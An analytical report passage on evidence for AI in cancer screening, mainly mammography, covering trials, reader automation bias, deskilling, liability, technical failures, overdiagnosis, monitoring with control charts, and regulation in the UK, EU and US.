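The large reductions in false positives all come from studies of stored scans, and neither randomised trial found a reduction. Similarly, in mammography, reading experiments showed gains in specificity that later live studies did not match. The lung malignancy models have the best chance of reducing false positives in live use, because so many people with benign nodules have repeat scans under the current size rules. The evidence for these models also comes from screening participants, unlike the evidence for the prostate MRI and pancreas models.

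The malignancy models have not been tested live, with their scores deciding who has another scan. Sybil's developers and partner hospitals plan two prospective trials, according to CHEST Physician. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Comparing AI vs Human Reading for Lung Cancer Screening* lists a randomised trial with 7,294 participants. Taipei Veterans General Hospital's *Evaluation of AI-assisted LDCT Screening in Lung Cancer* describes another that had not begun enrolling when it was registered.

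A trial of 7,294 people can provide useful evidence about false positives but little about missed cancers. If the false-positive rate is near the 12.8% of Lung-RADS, two equal groups would be enough to detect a relative change as small as about 17%. That threshold would be somewhat higher if the trial assigned people in clusters. But if 1% of participants have cancer, each group will contain only about 36 cases. MASAI's control group had about 355, which was still too few to establish whether AI prevents interval cancers.

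## Whether human readers correct the AI's errors

A human reader who can overrule the software is a safeguard only if they dismiss its false alarms and notice the cancers it misses. Software that detects more cancers than people do helps only if readers also accept its correct flags. In experiments, readers dismiss most false alarms, but they also dismiss many correct flags and find fewer cancers themselves when the software has marked nothing.

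### Arbitration in two London services

The largest test is *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which followed 45,602 women for 39 months after a mammogram. One arm used the decisions of the two original readers, and in the other, Google's software replaced the second reader. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then settled the 8,732 cases from both arms that needed arbitration. They had each woman's earlier images, the original readers' opinions and, in the AI arm, the software's marks.

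The table shows how many women at least one reader (human or software) flagged, and how many of them the programme would have recalled after arbitration. The counts come from the published percentages.

| | Two readers: flagged | Two readers: recalled | Reader and AI: flagged | Reader and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
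| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | 3,900 | 1,600 | 5,300 | 1,400 |

In the AI arm, arbitrators cleared nearly three-quarters of the healthy women whom the first reader or the software had flagged, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. The AI arm had about 1,400 more false alarms than the human arm before arbitration and slightly fewer afterward.

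Arbitration also removed most of the software's benefit. The AI arm flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers before arbitration and only 8.8% afterwards. It flagged 73 more interval and next-round cancers in total than the human arm, but only 10 more of these women would have been recalled. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, a difference that chance could explain. The study concludes that using AI as the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

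More cases also went to arbitration. At the first centre, which arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the second, they rose by only 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, because that centre arbitrates every recall and its readers already flag more women. By the study's estimate, reading time still fell by 36% and 44%, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. However, the published counts give a saving of only about a third at each centre under the same assumption.

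### Why readers dismissed correct flags

The arbitrators dismissed the software's flags on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, and the other 80 were found later. The arbitrators also dismissed 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for each cancer they dismissed. If they had accepted every flag, they would have recalled all those healthy women too.

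In many cases, the software had not marked the tumour. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women. The software marked at least one cancer correctly in 48 of them, but in the other 36 all its marks were in the wrong place. An arbitrator who saw harmless tissue at the marked spot in one of those 36 women was correct about that tissue but missed her cancer.

False marks may have led readers to distrust the correct ones. The cancer cases that readers dismissed had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. The software drew boxes around suspicious areas but did not score them or label them as masses or calcifications, so readers could not tell which marks had high confidence.

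Earlier images probably also influenced the dismissals. They were available for 75% of the dismissed cancer cases, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm, and readers knew that the software could not use them. A shadow that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged.

Readers said they were dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of the dismissed cancer cases, compared with 48% of all cases in the AI arm. This adds little, because a reader who has just rejected a flag is bound to think poorly of it. In a more informative survey at the end of the study, 15 of 21 readers "somewhat trusted" the software and only five trusted it more than that. Twelve thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications.

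Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and none of their decisions affected a patient. Readers with more practice might dismiss fewer correct flags. The senior readers in Aberdeen reviewed flags on current patients and accepted enough of these flags to find additional cancers.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Unlike an arbitrator, who knows that a case is in doubt, a radiologist reading a routine list with the software's marks on screen has no warning and may follow the software even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, and researchers measure it by giving readers deliberately wrong advice.

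In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from a supposed AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades, suggestion correct | Correct grades, suggestion wrong | Pull towards a grade that was too high |
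|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

The last column, a score for how far readers followed suggestions that were too high, is the most relevant to false positives. More experienced readers followed these suggestions considerably less, but even very experienced radiologists graded more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

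These figures overstate the danger in a clinic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists responded to supposed advice from an algorithm, not to a product in use. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many grades the radiologists would have got right on their own. A wrong grade also doesn't always change whether a woman is recalled.

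A 2026 experiment in Milan found a weaker effect. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with software recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had shifted by one BI-RADS category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When the recommendation appeared first, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36% of cases. The rate was 42% for the least experienced and 30% for the most experienced.

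The experiment closest to real screening used real errors by a commercial product. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 examinations without AI, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's software. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at fewer points per second on these images.

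The software's false alarms had the opposite effect from the one in the Dratsch experiment. For the 14 healthy women whom the software wrongly marked, readers made fewer false positives with the marks than without them, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This is probably because the software showed a score beside each mark, some as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured the readers. In an example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the marks on a healthy woman's images scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it.

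*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also found that adding AI information to a test set rich in cancers raised radiologists' specificity from 67% to 86% but lowered their sensitivity from 81% to 75%. Software can therefore reduce false positives by reassuring radiologists, but it also reassures them about some women who have cancer.

Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to reduce missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They advise doing this without adding marks, because marks slow reading down. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Changing the threshold can't achieve both aims, so manufacturers would need a better model.

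The harm depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose it leaves 8 of the 80 cancers in the worked example unmarked. At the rates Taib and colleagues measured, a reader would find about three of the eight with AI and nearly six without it. Finding three more of the other 72 cancers would make up for the loss. Live studies such as MASAI suggest that the gain is usually larger, but a rise in total detection can hide that readers have become worse at finding the cancers the software misses.

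### Readers who distrust the software

Algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reported signs of it in Strasbourg. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, the first opinion came at random from Breast-SlimView, the software used in the Mexican study, or from a human colleague.

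The odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the software as when it came from a colleague. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct flags from the software but, by the published counts, none from a colleague. Much of this scepticism was justified, because the software's specificity was only 72%, compared with 85% for the human first readers. Even after the corrections, starting with AI would have led to 208 recalls per 1,000 women in a screening population, compared with 168 when starting with a human reader.

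Readers dismissed 63% of the software's false alarms over large benign calcifications and 46% of those over tiny ones, but only 21% of those over benign masses. A screening programme therefore can't assume that readers will correct every type of false positive equally well.

The experiments' designs help reconcile the Strasbourg and Dratsch results. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which gave readers a reason to trust the system. The Strasbourg readers received a summary of the software's accuracy and common failures, then saw it raise many false alarms. Readers seem to adjust their trust to a system's overall record, which is sensible but does not help them recognise the particular cases it gets wrong.

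### Loss of skill and fewer normal images

Readers who rely on AI for years may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. These include adenomas, which can become cancer. AI software marks possible polyps on the live video.

In a Polish study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using AI in other colonoscopies. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. The study was observational and compared different patients in the two periods. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other changes in patients or working conditions could explain some of the fall.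 They wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

A Norwegian trial tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI and found no loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

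| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high after AI as before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted for differences between patients. That interval is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret, because by the last phase they had more than a year of additional practice, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that phase. The doctors used AI for only about 130 colonoscopies each on average, so the trial doesn't show the effect of years of use.

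Neither study involved mammograms. Reading a still image differs from steering a camera, and a radiologist in a double-reading programme can compare their decisions with a colleague's. The colonoscopy results are a reason to measure radiologists' unaided accuracy from time to time, but they don't predict how much it will change.

Triage could also affect radiologists by removing normal images from their lists. If software clears the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations and almost none of the screen-detected cancers are among them, the share of women with cancer on the remaining list rises from 0.8% to about 2.6%. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may then lower their own threshold for recall without noticing. In its experiment, radiologists reading a cancer-enriched list without AI had a specificity of 67%, against 98% at the original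 screening. Part of that gap is probably due to the laboratory effect, and the list was far richer in cancer than a triaged one would be.

Trainees could lose more, since they learn which shadows are harmless by reading thousands of normal mammograms. They are also the most susceptible to wrong advice, as the Milan and Dratsch experiments show. A programme could give trainees unfiltered lists, but AI would then save less reading time.

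### Lawsuits and the recorded flag

Radiologists also have a legal reason to accept a flag they think is wrong. Missed breast cancer has long been a leading cause of malpractice suits in the United States. Joann Elmore, who surveyed radiologists about malpractice in 2002 and 2006, told Radiology Today that doctors respond by ordering more tests. With AI, if a radiologist dismisses a flag and the patient turns out to have cancer, there is also a record that the software raised a suspicion.

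In an experiment published in 2025, mock jurors judged a fictional radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to find the radiologist liable if AI had detected the abnormality, which Medicine@Brown (2025) describes as an "AI penalty". When both the software and the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, half the jurors sided with the patient. The share fell to a third when jurors also learned how often the software's negative results were wrong.

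The radiologist's workflow also affected how people assigned blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault for reading the scan only once, after seeing the flag. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing it.

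These jurors considered only cases of missed disease. A woman recalled unnecessarily has little reason to sue, so the legal risk pushes radiologists towards false positives. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that patients suffer the anxiety and discomfort of further tests as a result.

Some evidence suggests that radiologists decide differently when they are told the AI's result will be kept on file. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists decide whether 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. The supposed AI system was wrong on 12 of them. In some sessions, the researchers said they would keep the AI result on file, and in another they said they would delete it.

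| Radiologists' errors on X-rays where the AI was wrong | Cancers missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Keeping the result raised false positives by 5.5 percentage points compared with deleting it. The wrong advice raised them by about 30 points, whether the result was kept or deleted. The analysis included only five radiologists, who faced no real risk of a lawsuit, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller. The London arbitrators, who dismissed most of the software's false alarms, faced no such risk either.

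### Changing how readers see the result

The simplest proposed remedy is to hide the software's result until the radiologist has read the images. This barely helped in Milan, where radiologists who had already made a correct assessment changed it to match the software's wrong advice in 34% of cases. When the advice came first, radiologists followed it in 36% of cases.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result probably gives more protection if the system records the radiologist's first opinion and prevents unnoticed changes to it. ScreenTrustCAD worked this way. PRAIM's safety net also waited for the radiologist's judgement, although the "normal" tags could reassure readers beforehand. The mock-juror results suggest that a recorded first reading would also make it legally safer for radiologists to dismiss an AI flag.

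A second remedy is to mark the suspicious areas on the image. In Milan, the radiologists followed wrong advice half as often (in 18% of cases) when they also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the software's result. But the heatmap session always came last, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In the chest X-ray experiment, where the session with boxes also came last, missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% with the boxes. False positives fell too, but that could have been chance.

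*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography pilot study, found that errors did not differ significantly between radiologists who received different amounts of explanation, or between groups primed with different attitudes towards AI. The London arbitrators dismissed 48 cancers that the software had correctly marked with boxes, which don't help a reader who can't see why the tissue is suspicious.

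Scores might help readers separate strong suspicions from weak ones. Dratsch recommends showing the probability of each result, according to RSNA. The London study suggests showing a confidence value for each box. But the readers in the Taib experiment had scores and still missed more cancers. Numbers can also change a reader's decision without changing how they interpret the image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, trainees sometimes chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong risk estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, the management plan still followed the estimate.

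Telling readers that an opinion comes from software is easy and seems to help them correct errors. In Strasbourg, second readers corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew whether the first reader was human or AI, and 13.6% when they did not.

Feedback on errors is the least tested remedy, and none of these experiments tested its effect. Before the London study, every reader worked through 100 examinations that showed the software's decision and the true outcome. The study suggests that feedback comparing the software's predictions with actual outcomes may also help readers interpret its marks.

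Feedback is also slow in live screening. A British reader who dismisses a flag may not learn whether the flag was correct until the woman's next screen, three years later. A service could provide feedback sooner by running its current software on stored examinations with known outcomes and showing readers the cases where they and the software disagree. However, those images would often come from older scanners, and the software may make different mistakes on them.

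## Safety risks and safeguards in screening programmes

A fault in shared software can affect every site that uses it, sometimes starting on the same day. A radiologist who starts recalling too many healthy women affects only the women whose mammograms she reads, and in most of Europe a colleague also reads those images.

If 100 readers each drift from their usual recall rate by about one percentage point, some upwards and some downwards, most of the changes cancel out and the programme's overall rate moves by only about 0.1 points. If every site uses the same product and it raises the final recall rate by one point, the programme's overall rate rises by the full point. In the UK, which screens about 2.1 million women a year, that would mean 21,000 more recalls a year, or about 400 a week.

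Nearly all of these women would be healthy, without symptoms, and there because the programme invited them. If the software consistently missed one type of cancer, the fault would be harder to notice, because the women affected would be given a normal result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* warns of such blind spots and cites computer-aided detection as a precedent. Using several products, as the EDITH trial does, limits how far one fault can spread, but the programme then has to maintain several sets of thresholds.

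### Unreadable images and technical failures

In GEMINI, the Aberdeen study, the Mia software could not read 1,260 examinations, 10.4% of those it received. De Vries and colleagues call this relatively high compared with other products. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Google's software excluded 8.7% of women because they had breast implants, had more or fewer than the standard four images, or needed their images retaken.

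Women whose images the software cannot read still need two human readers, so replacing the second reader with AI reduces initial human readings by 46%, not 50%. The women whom Google's software excluded did not differ significantly from the rest in age, ethnicity, deprivation or screening outcome. This makes it less likely that one group misses any benefit of AI because its images are unreadable.

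A more basic failure affected more women in Aberdeen. An old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, never reached the AI. The table shows how much these missing images matter to the study's main benefit, the detection of 11 additional cancers.

| Women counted | Number | Additional cancers per 1,000 |
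|---|---|---|
| Only those whose images the AI read | 10,889 | 1.0 |
| Also those with unreadable images | 12,149 | 0.9 |
| Also those whose images never reached the AI | 17,141 | 0.6 |

In Aberdeen, two people read every examination anyway, so nobody lost a human reading. If AI had replaced the second reader, the same error would have left thousands of women with one reading unless someone noticed that the AI results were missing. Staff should have time to notice, because in the London test the software's result was typically ready 18 minutes after the scan, and the first human reading came two days later.

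A complete AI breakdown is less dangerous and easier to manage than a partial one in which results go missing and nobody notices. If AI failed across the UK for a week, about 40,000 examinations would need a second human reader. At 59 seconds each, the average that de Vries and colleagues cite, that is about 660 hours of work. The programme could cope if it still had enough trained readers.

Existing computer systems make such gaps more likely. At the time of the London test, the national breast screening software could not record AI results automatically, and eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed relied on paper to guide each examination through its readings. Staff valued the paper as a check that women received the correct results. Software can't read the paper, so a programme that goes fully digital needs to replace that check.

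### Updates to scanners and software

A scanner upgrade can change AI software's results even when the clinic has not changed the software itself. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) reported that an upgrade in Aberdeen roughly tripled the share of women flagged by the AI software Mia. They recommend checking thresholds before using the software in any new setting and monitoring it afterwards.

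Before GEMINI began, Mia's manufacturer recommended recalibrating it, but lack of time and the approvals process prevented this. The researchers used thresholds from their earlier study and paused all changes to the scanners for the study's seven months, which a permanent programme could not do indefinitely. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a scanner software change before the study started may explain the difference.

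Mackenzie and colleagues reviewed 14 years of records from Hologic machines that one British medical physics department tests. Between two and six software versions were in use at once. The department usually tests each machine every six months, so a software change made just after one test could affect half a year of screening before the next.

A computer could detect many of these changes at once, because every image file has a header that records the scanner's software version. The processing settings are harder to track because each manufacturer stores them in a different part of the header, and the relevant Hologic entry can contain up to 145 items. Mackenzie and colleagues think AI suppliers, scanner manufacturers, screening units and medical physicists share responsibility for preventing harm from such changes. A programme therefore needs to specify which of them checks for changes.

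Updates to the AI need the same caution. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara and stress that the net benefit of AI in practice is still unknown, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*.

### Overdiagnosis

An overdiagnosed woman has a real cancer, unlike a woman with a false positive, but it would never have caused her problems. She may have surgery and radiotherapy for it, and neither she nor her doctor can know that the treatment was unnecessary. Wang and colleagues report that estimates of the share of screen-detected breast cancers that are overdiagnosed range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

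Overdiagnosed cancers count as successes in nearly every measure of a screening programme. They raise the cancer detection rate, sensitivity and PPV, so an AI system that found only harmless tumours would score highly on all three.

Some ductal carcinoma in situ never spreads beyond the milk ducts, so a large rise in these cases is more worrying than a rise in invasive cancer. The table shows the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women.

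| | In situ, without AI | In situ, with AI | Invasive, without AI | Invasive, with AI | In situ share of the additional cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 30% |
| PRAIM, weighted | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | about 60% |
| GEMINI, extra read | 2.1 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 36% |

In all three studies, in situ cancers made up 14% to 22% of the cancers found without AI and a larger share of the additional cancers found with it. This raises concern about overdiagnosis, especially in PRAIM, but does not prove it. High-grade in situ cancer often becomes invasive, and three of the four additional in situ cases in GEMINI were high-grade. None of GEMINI's seven additional invasive cancers was lowest-grade. However, some small invasive cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm.

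In the Google evaluation's simulation, 93% of the cancers found only with AI's help were "higher risk". That category included every invasive cancer, however small or slow-growing, along with high-grade in situ cancer, so the figure doesn't show how many of the extra cancers were small or slow-growing. Of the cancers lost under the AI arrangement, 88% were also higher risk.

Following both groups of a randomised trial for many years would provide better evidence. After two years, MASAI's AI group had about 65 more cancer diagnoses than its control group. If AI only found those cancers earlier, the control group should eventually have a similar number of diagnoses. If the gap remained long after screening had stopped, with no fall in advanced cancers or deaths in the AI group, that would be strong evidence of harm.

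The comparison can fail in two ways. While screening continues, a gap between the groups may persist only because AI keeps finding cancers sooner. If the control group also gets AI at its next screen, the software will find the same kind of harmless tumours there, and the gap will close even if overdiagnosis is common. A programme that switches everyone to AI soon after a successful trial therefore loses its best chance to measure this harm.

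### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring detects a rise in false positives much sooner than a rise in missed cancers. The table uses the same sample-size calculation as the comparison of ethnic groups, with an 80% chance of detecting each change. It assumes that 8 in 1,000 women have cancer and that a service screens 1,000 women a month.

| Change | Women needed before and after the change | Time to collect each group |
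|---|---|---|
| Software flags 30% of women instead of 10% | about 60 | 2 days |
| Recall rate rises from 4% to 6% | about 1,900 | 2 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% | about 36,000 | 3 years |
| The same fall, measured only by cancers found | about 146,000 | 12 years |

The first row resembles the jump in Aberdeen, which daily monitoring would have revealed within the week. The third row assumes that the programme eventually learns about every cancer it missed, which in Britain means waiting up to three more years for interval cancers. A service can't avoid this wait by watching its detection rate, because the rate would fall only from 6.4 to 5.6 per 1,000 (last row), a difference that chance can easily produce in a smaller sample.

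Combining data from many sites helps detect some faults. The UK screens 36,000 women in less than a week, so national monitoring could detect a fault that affected everyone as soon as follow-up was complete. But if the software failed on only one model of scanner, the national average would barely change. A programme therefore needs to monitor both the national results and the results for each scanner model and software version.

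*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists the scarcity of confirmed outcomes as an open problem. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that tests for changes in the data were more sensitive with larger batches of images, so small hospitals may have to test less often to keep the tests sensitive.

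### Control charts

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If 30 centres each test for a change every month at the usual 5% significance level, one or two will appear to have a problem even when nothing is wrong. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart reduces this difficulty by adding up small deviations over time instead of judging each month separately. The total *S* after week *t* is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*),

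where *z*ₜ is the number of standard deviations by which that week's result exceeds its usual level, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart signals an alarm when *S* passes a limit *h*.

Suppose a service screens 250 women a week, its software usually flags 12% of them with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 4. If the share rises to 18%, each week adds 2.5 to the total, which passes *h* and triggers the alarm in the second week. If the share rises only to 14%, each week adds 0.5, and the alarm comes in the ninth week. The 0.5 added by a single week at 14% disappears once the share returns to normal. A second chart can track falls in the same way, which may be the first sign that the software is missing cancers.

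*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied such charts to simulated changes in the mix of women screened. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested them on chest X-ray software, adjusting for patients' age and sex. The FAMOS platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers collected one site's data too late to reanalyse the results. A breast screening programme that has to wait three years to identify interval cancers must keep its records much longer.

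A chart of flag rates can't show whether the flags are correct, and the rates can also shift because of a real change in the women attending.

### Checks before and after launch

A silent test like the one in London is the safest way to find a wrong threshold before it affects anyone's care. The London test ran for eight weeks, though the researchers would have preferred longer. EDITH will begin at each centre with a set-up phase in which two people read every examination as usual while the AI also runs. According to the University of Warwick, readers may consider the AI's result during this phase. This lets them get used to the AI, but it means the phase is not a silent test.

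Local calibration also has to cover the machines a programme owns. About 16% of the NHS programme's machines are made by Siemens, but only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's software came from Siemens machines. Of the 35 cancers imaged on Siemens machines in the arbitration study, the AI arm found two fewer than the human arm. The difference could be due to chance, but those running a national programme would want to check this before launch.

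After launch, screening programmes can test the scanner and the AI separately. Technicians test the scanner by X-raying a phantom, an object with a known structure. If the phantom's image changes, the scanner has changed. Programmes can test the AI by running it on a fixed set of stored mammograms with known outcomes. Because the images stay the same, a change in the scores means that the AI has changed. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a comparison of two versions of one product on test sets that the NHS already uses to check its human readers.

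Neither stored mammograms nor phantoms (test objects that imitate the breast) can test the whole system. Stored mammograms can't reveal a new fault in a scanner. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that image processing may treat a phantom differently from breast tissue, and that phantoms of the same type vary in construction. De Vries and colleagues suggest more realistic breast phantoms.

If software clears examinations without a human reading them, a programme can no longer compare the software's decisions with a human reader's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. It warns against relying on reports of harm, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices.

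In mammography, such a sample would have to be very large. In the Norwegian data, the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained 1.8% of the cancers that screening had found. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women and the software clears that 70%, it would miss about one cancer in every 6,500 cleared examinations. Checking 5% of the cleared examinations would reveal one missed cancer for about every 185,000 women screened. Even if the software stopped working and cleared the same share of women at random, the check would find only about two cancers per 10,000 women screened. Regular tests with known cancers would expose such a failure much sooner.

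Audits by subgroup take even longer. Two months of data from the two London services were not enough for a firm conclusion about fairness. The researchers recommend combining several measures over rolling periods, with central oversight, and want the NHS to record ethnicity more completely. Without ethnicity data, even a very large programme can't check whether one ethnic group has more false positives than another.

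A stopping rule states in advance which results will lead a programme to pause the software, who can pause it and who will read the images during the pause. A programme could base its rule on the limits that the London researchers set on flags and arbitration. Missed cancers need a different trigger, because statistics on them arrive too late. A programme could review each interval cancer in which the software had cleared the screening images, and pause the software if several of these cancers came from the same scanner model or looked alike.

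### Who decides, and on what evidence

In the United States, a company usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling mammography AI. It must show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The evidence typically includes a study in which radiologists read stored images with and without the software. The company does not have to show that the product reduces false positives or deaths in everyday screening. Each clinic then decides whether to buy the product.

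Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA has also been able to approve planned updates in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts this "predetermined change control plan", the company can make those changes without a new application. The plan covers only the company's own product, so it would not prevent the problem in Aberdeen, where another company's scanner software changed.

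In the European Union, mammography AI needs a CE mark under the medical device regulation. An independent organisation called a notified body normally reviews the evidence first, and the manufacturer must monitor the product after launch and report serious incidents. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes such software as high-risk and adds requirements for training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them until August 2028.

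A CE mark allows a company to sell a product but doesn't oblige a screening programme to use it. The European Commission's breast cancer guidelines strongly recommend mammography every two years for women aged 50 to 69, according to Wang and colleagues, and they favour double reading over single reading. Each country decides how to run its own programme.

The UK National Screening Committee has not recommended AI for breast screening since it considered the Freeman review. It later invited researchers to lead a prospective evaluation (UK National Screening Committee, 2023). Its *UK NSC meeting agenda June 2026* (2026) does not include AI for breast screening, and NHS rules still require two human readers. The government and the screening services will receive the results of EDITH and decide whether to adopt AI.

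The UK National Screening Committee supports screening only if there is evidence that it does more good than harm. It applied this test to prostate cancer in March 2026 (*UK NSC draft minutes March 2026*, 2026). Many of the nearly 1,000 responses to its consultation called for screening all men in the eligible age range. The committee still declined to recommend this, mainly because some men would become incontinent or impotent after treatment they did not need. Evidence that AI finds more cancers is therefore unlikely to be enough to persuade the committee to recommend it.

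Other British authorities have been similarly cautious. A government minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AI in screening was "still in a trial phase" and would not be part of the new targeted prostate programme, according to Hansard's *Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026). Yesil's *UK NHS Pauses Full Prostate AI Rollout* (2026) reports that draft guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and tests, would let the NHS use five AI products for prostate imaging for two years while it gathers evidence. The NHS could use them only as second readers.

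### Where AI is in routine use

De Vries and colleagues report that some clinics in the United States and Hungary, and the programme in Denmark's Capital Region, already use AI in breast screening. The German sites in PRAIM also used it in their normal work. The history of computer-aided detection shows that routine use does not prove benefit.

Some American clinics charge women for AI analysis of their scans. RadNet, the imaging company that owns DeepHealth, has offered it for about $40, which insurance generally does not cover. In the ASSURE study of DeepHealth's software, screening with AI found about one additional cancer per 1,000 women. At that rate, women would together pay about $40,000 for each additional cancer found, before the cost of any further tests. Charging also makes access depend on what a woman can afford, whether or not she would benefit.

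### Adopt now or wait

One argument for adopting AI now is the shortage of readers. According to the arbitration study, the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and the shortfall is forecast to reach 40% by 2028. MASAI showed that a programme can cut human readings by 44% without more false positives or a large increase in interval cancers. If AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women in the UK, each year of delay in adopting it would mean about 2,100 cancers found later than they could have been.

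AI may also save money. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled 100,000 British women invited to screening from age 50. Replacing both human readers with AI was the most cost-effective option and would save the NHS about £26 million a year, or 13% of the programme's spending. Replacing one reader was also cost-effective. Adding AI to two human readers produced the greatest health benefit but was not worth its cost.

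One argument for waiting is that these gains may not carry over to Britain. In the arbitration study, using AI as second reader raised detection only from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that chance could explain. Across the UK, that would mean about 420 more cancers detected a year instead of 2,100, and possibly none. According to the economic modelling study, the improvements in accuracy are also small and may shrink in practice. The model's cheapest option, AI with no human reader, has the least evidence behind it, because no randomised trial of breast screening has reported results for it.

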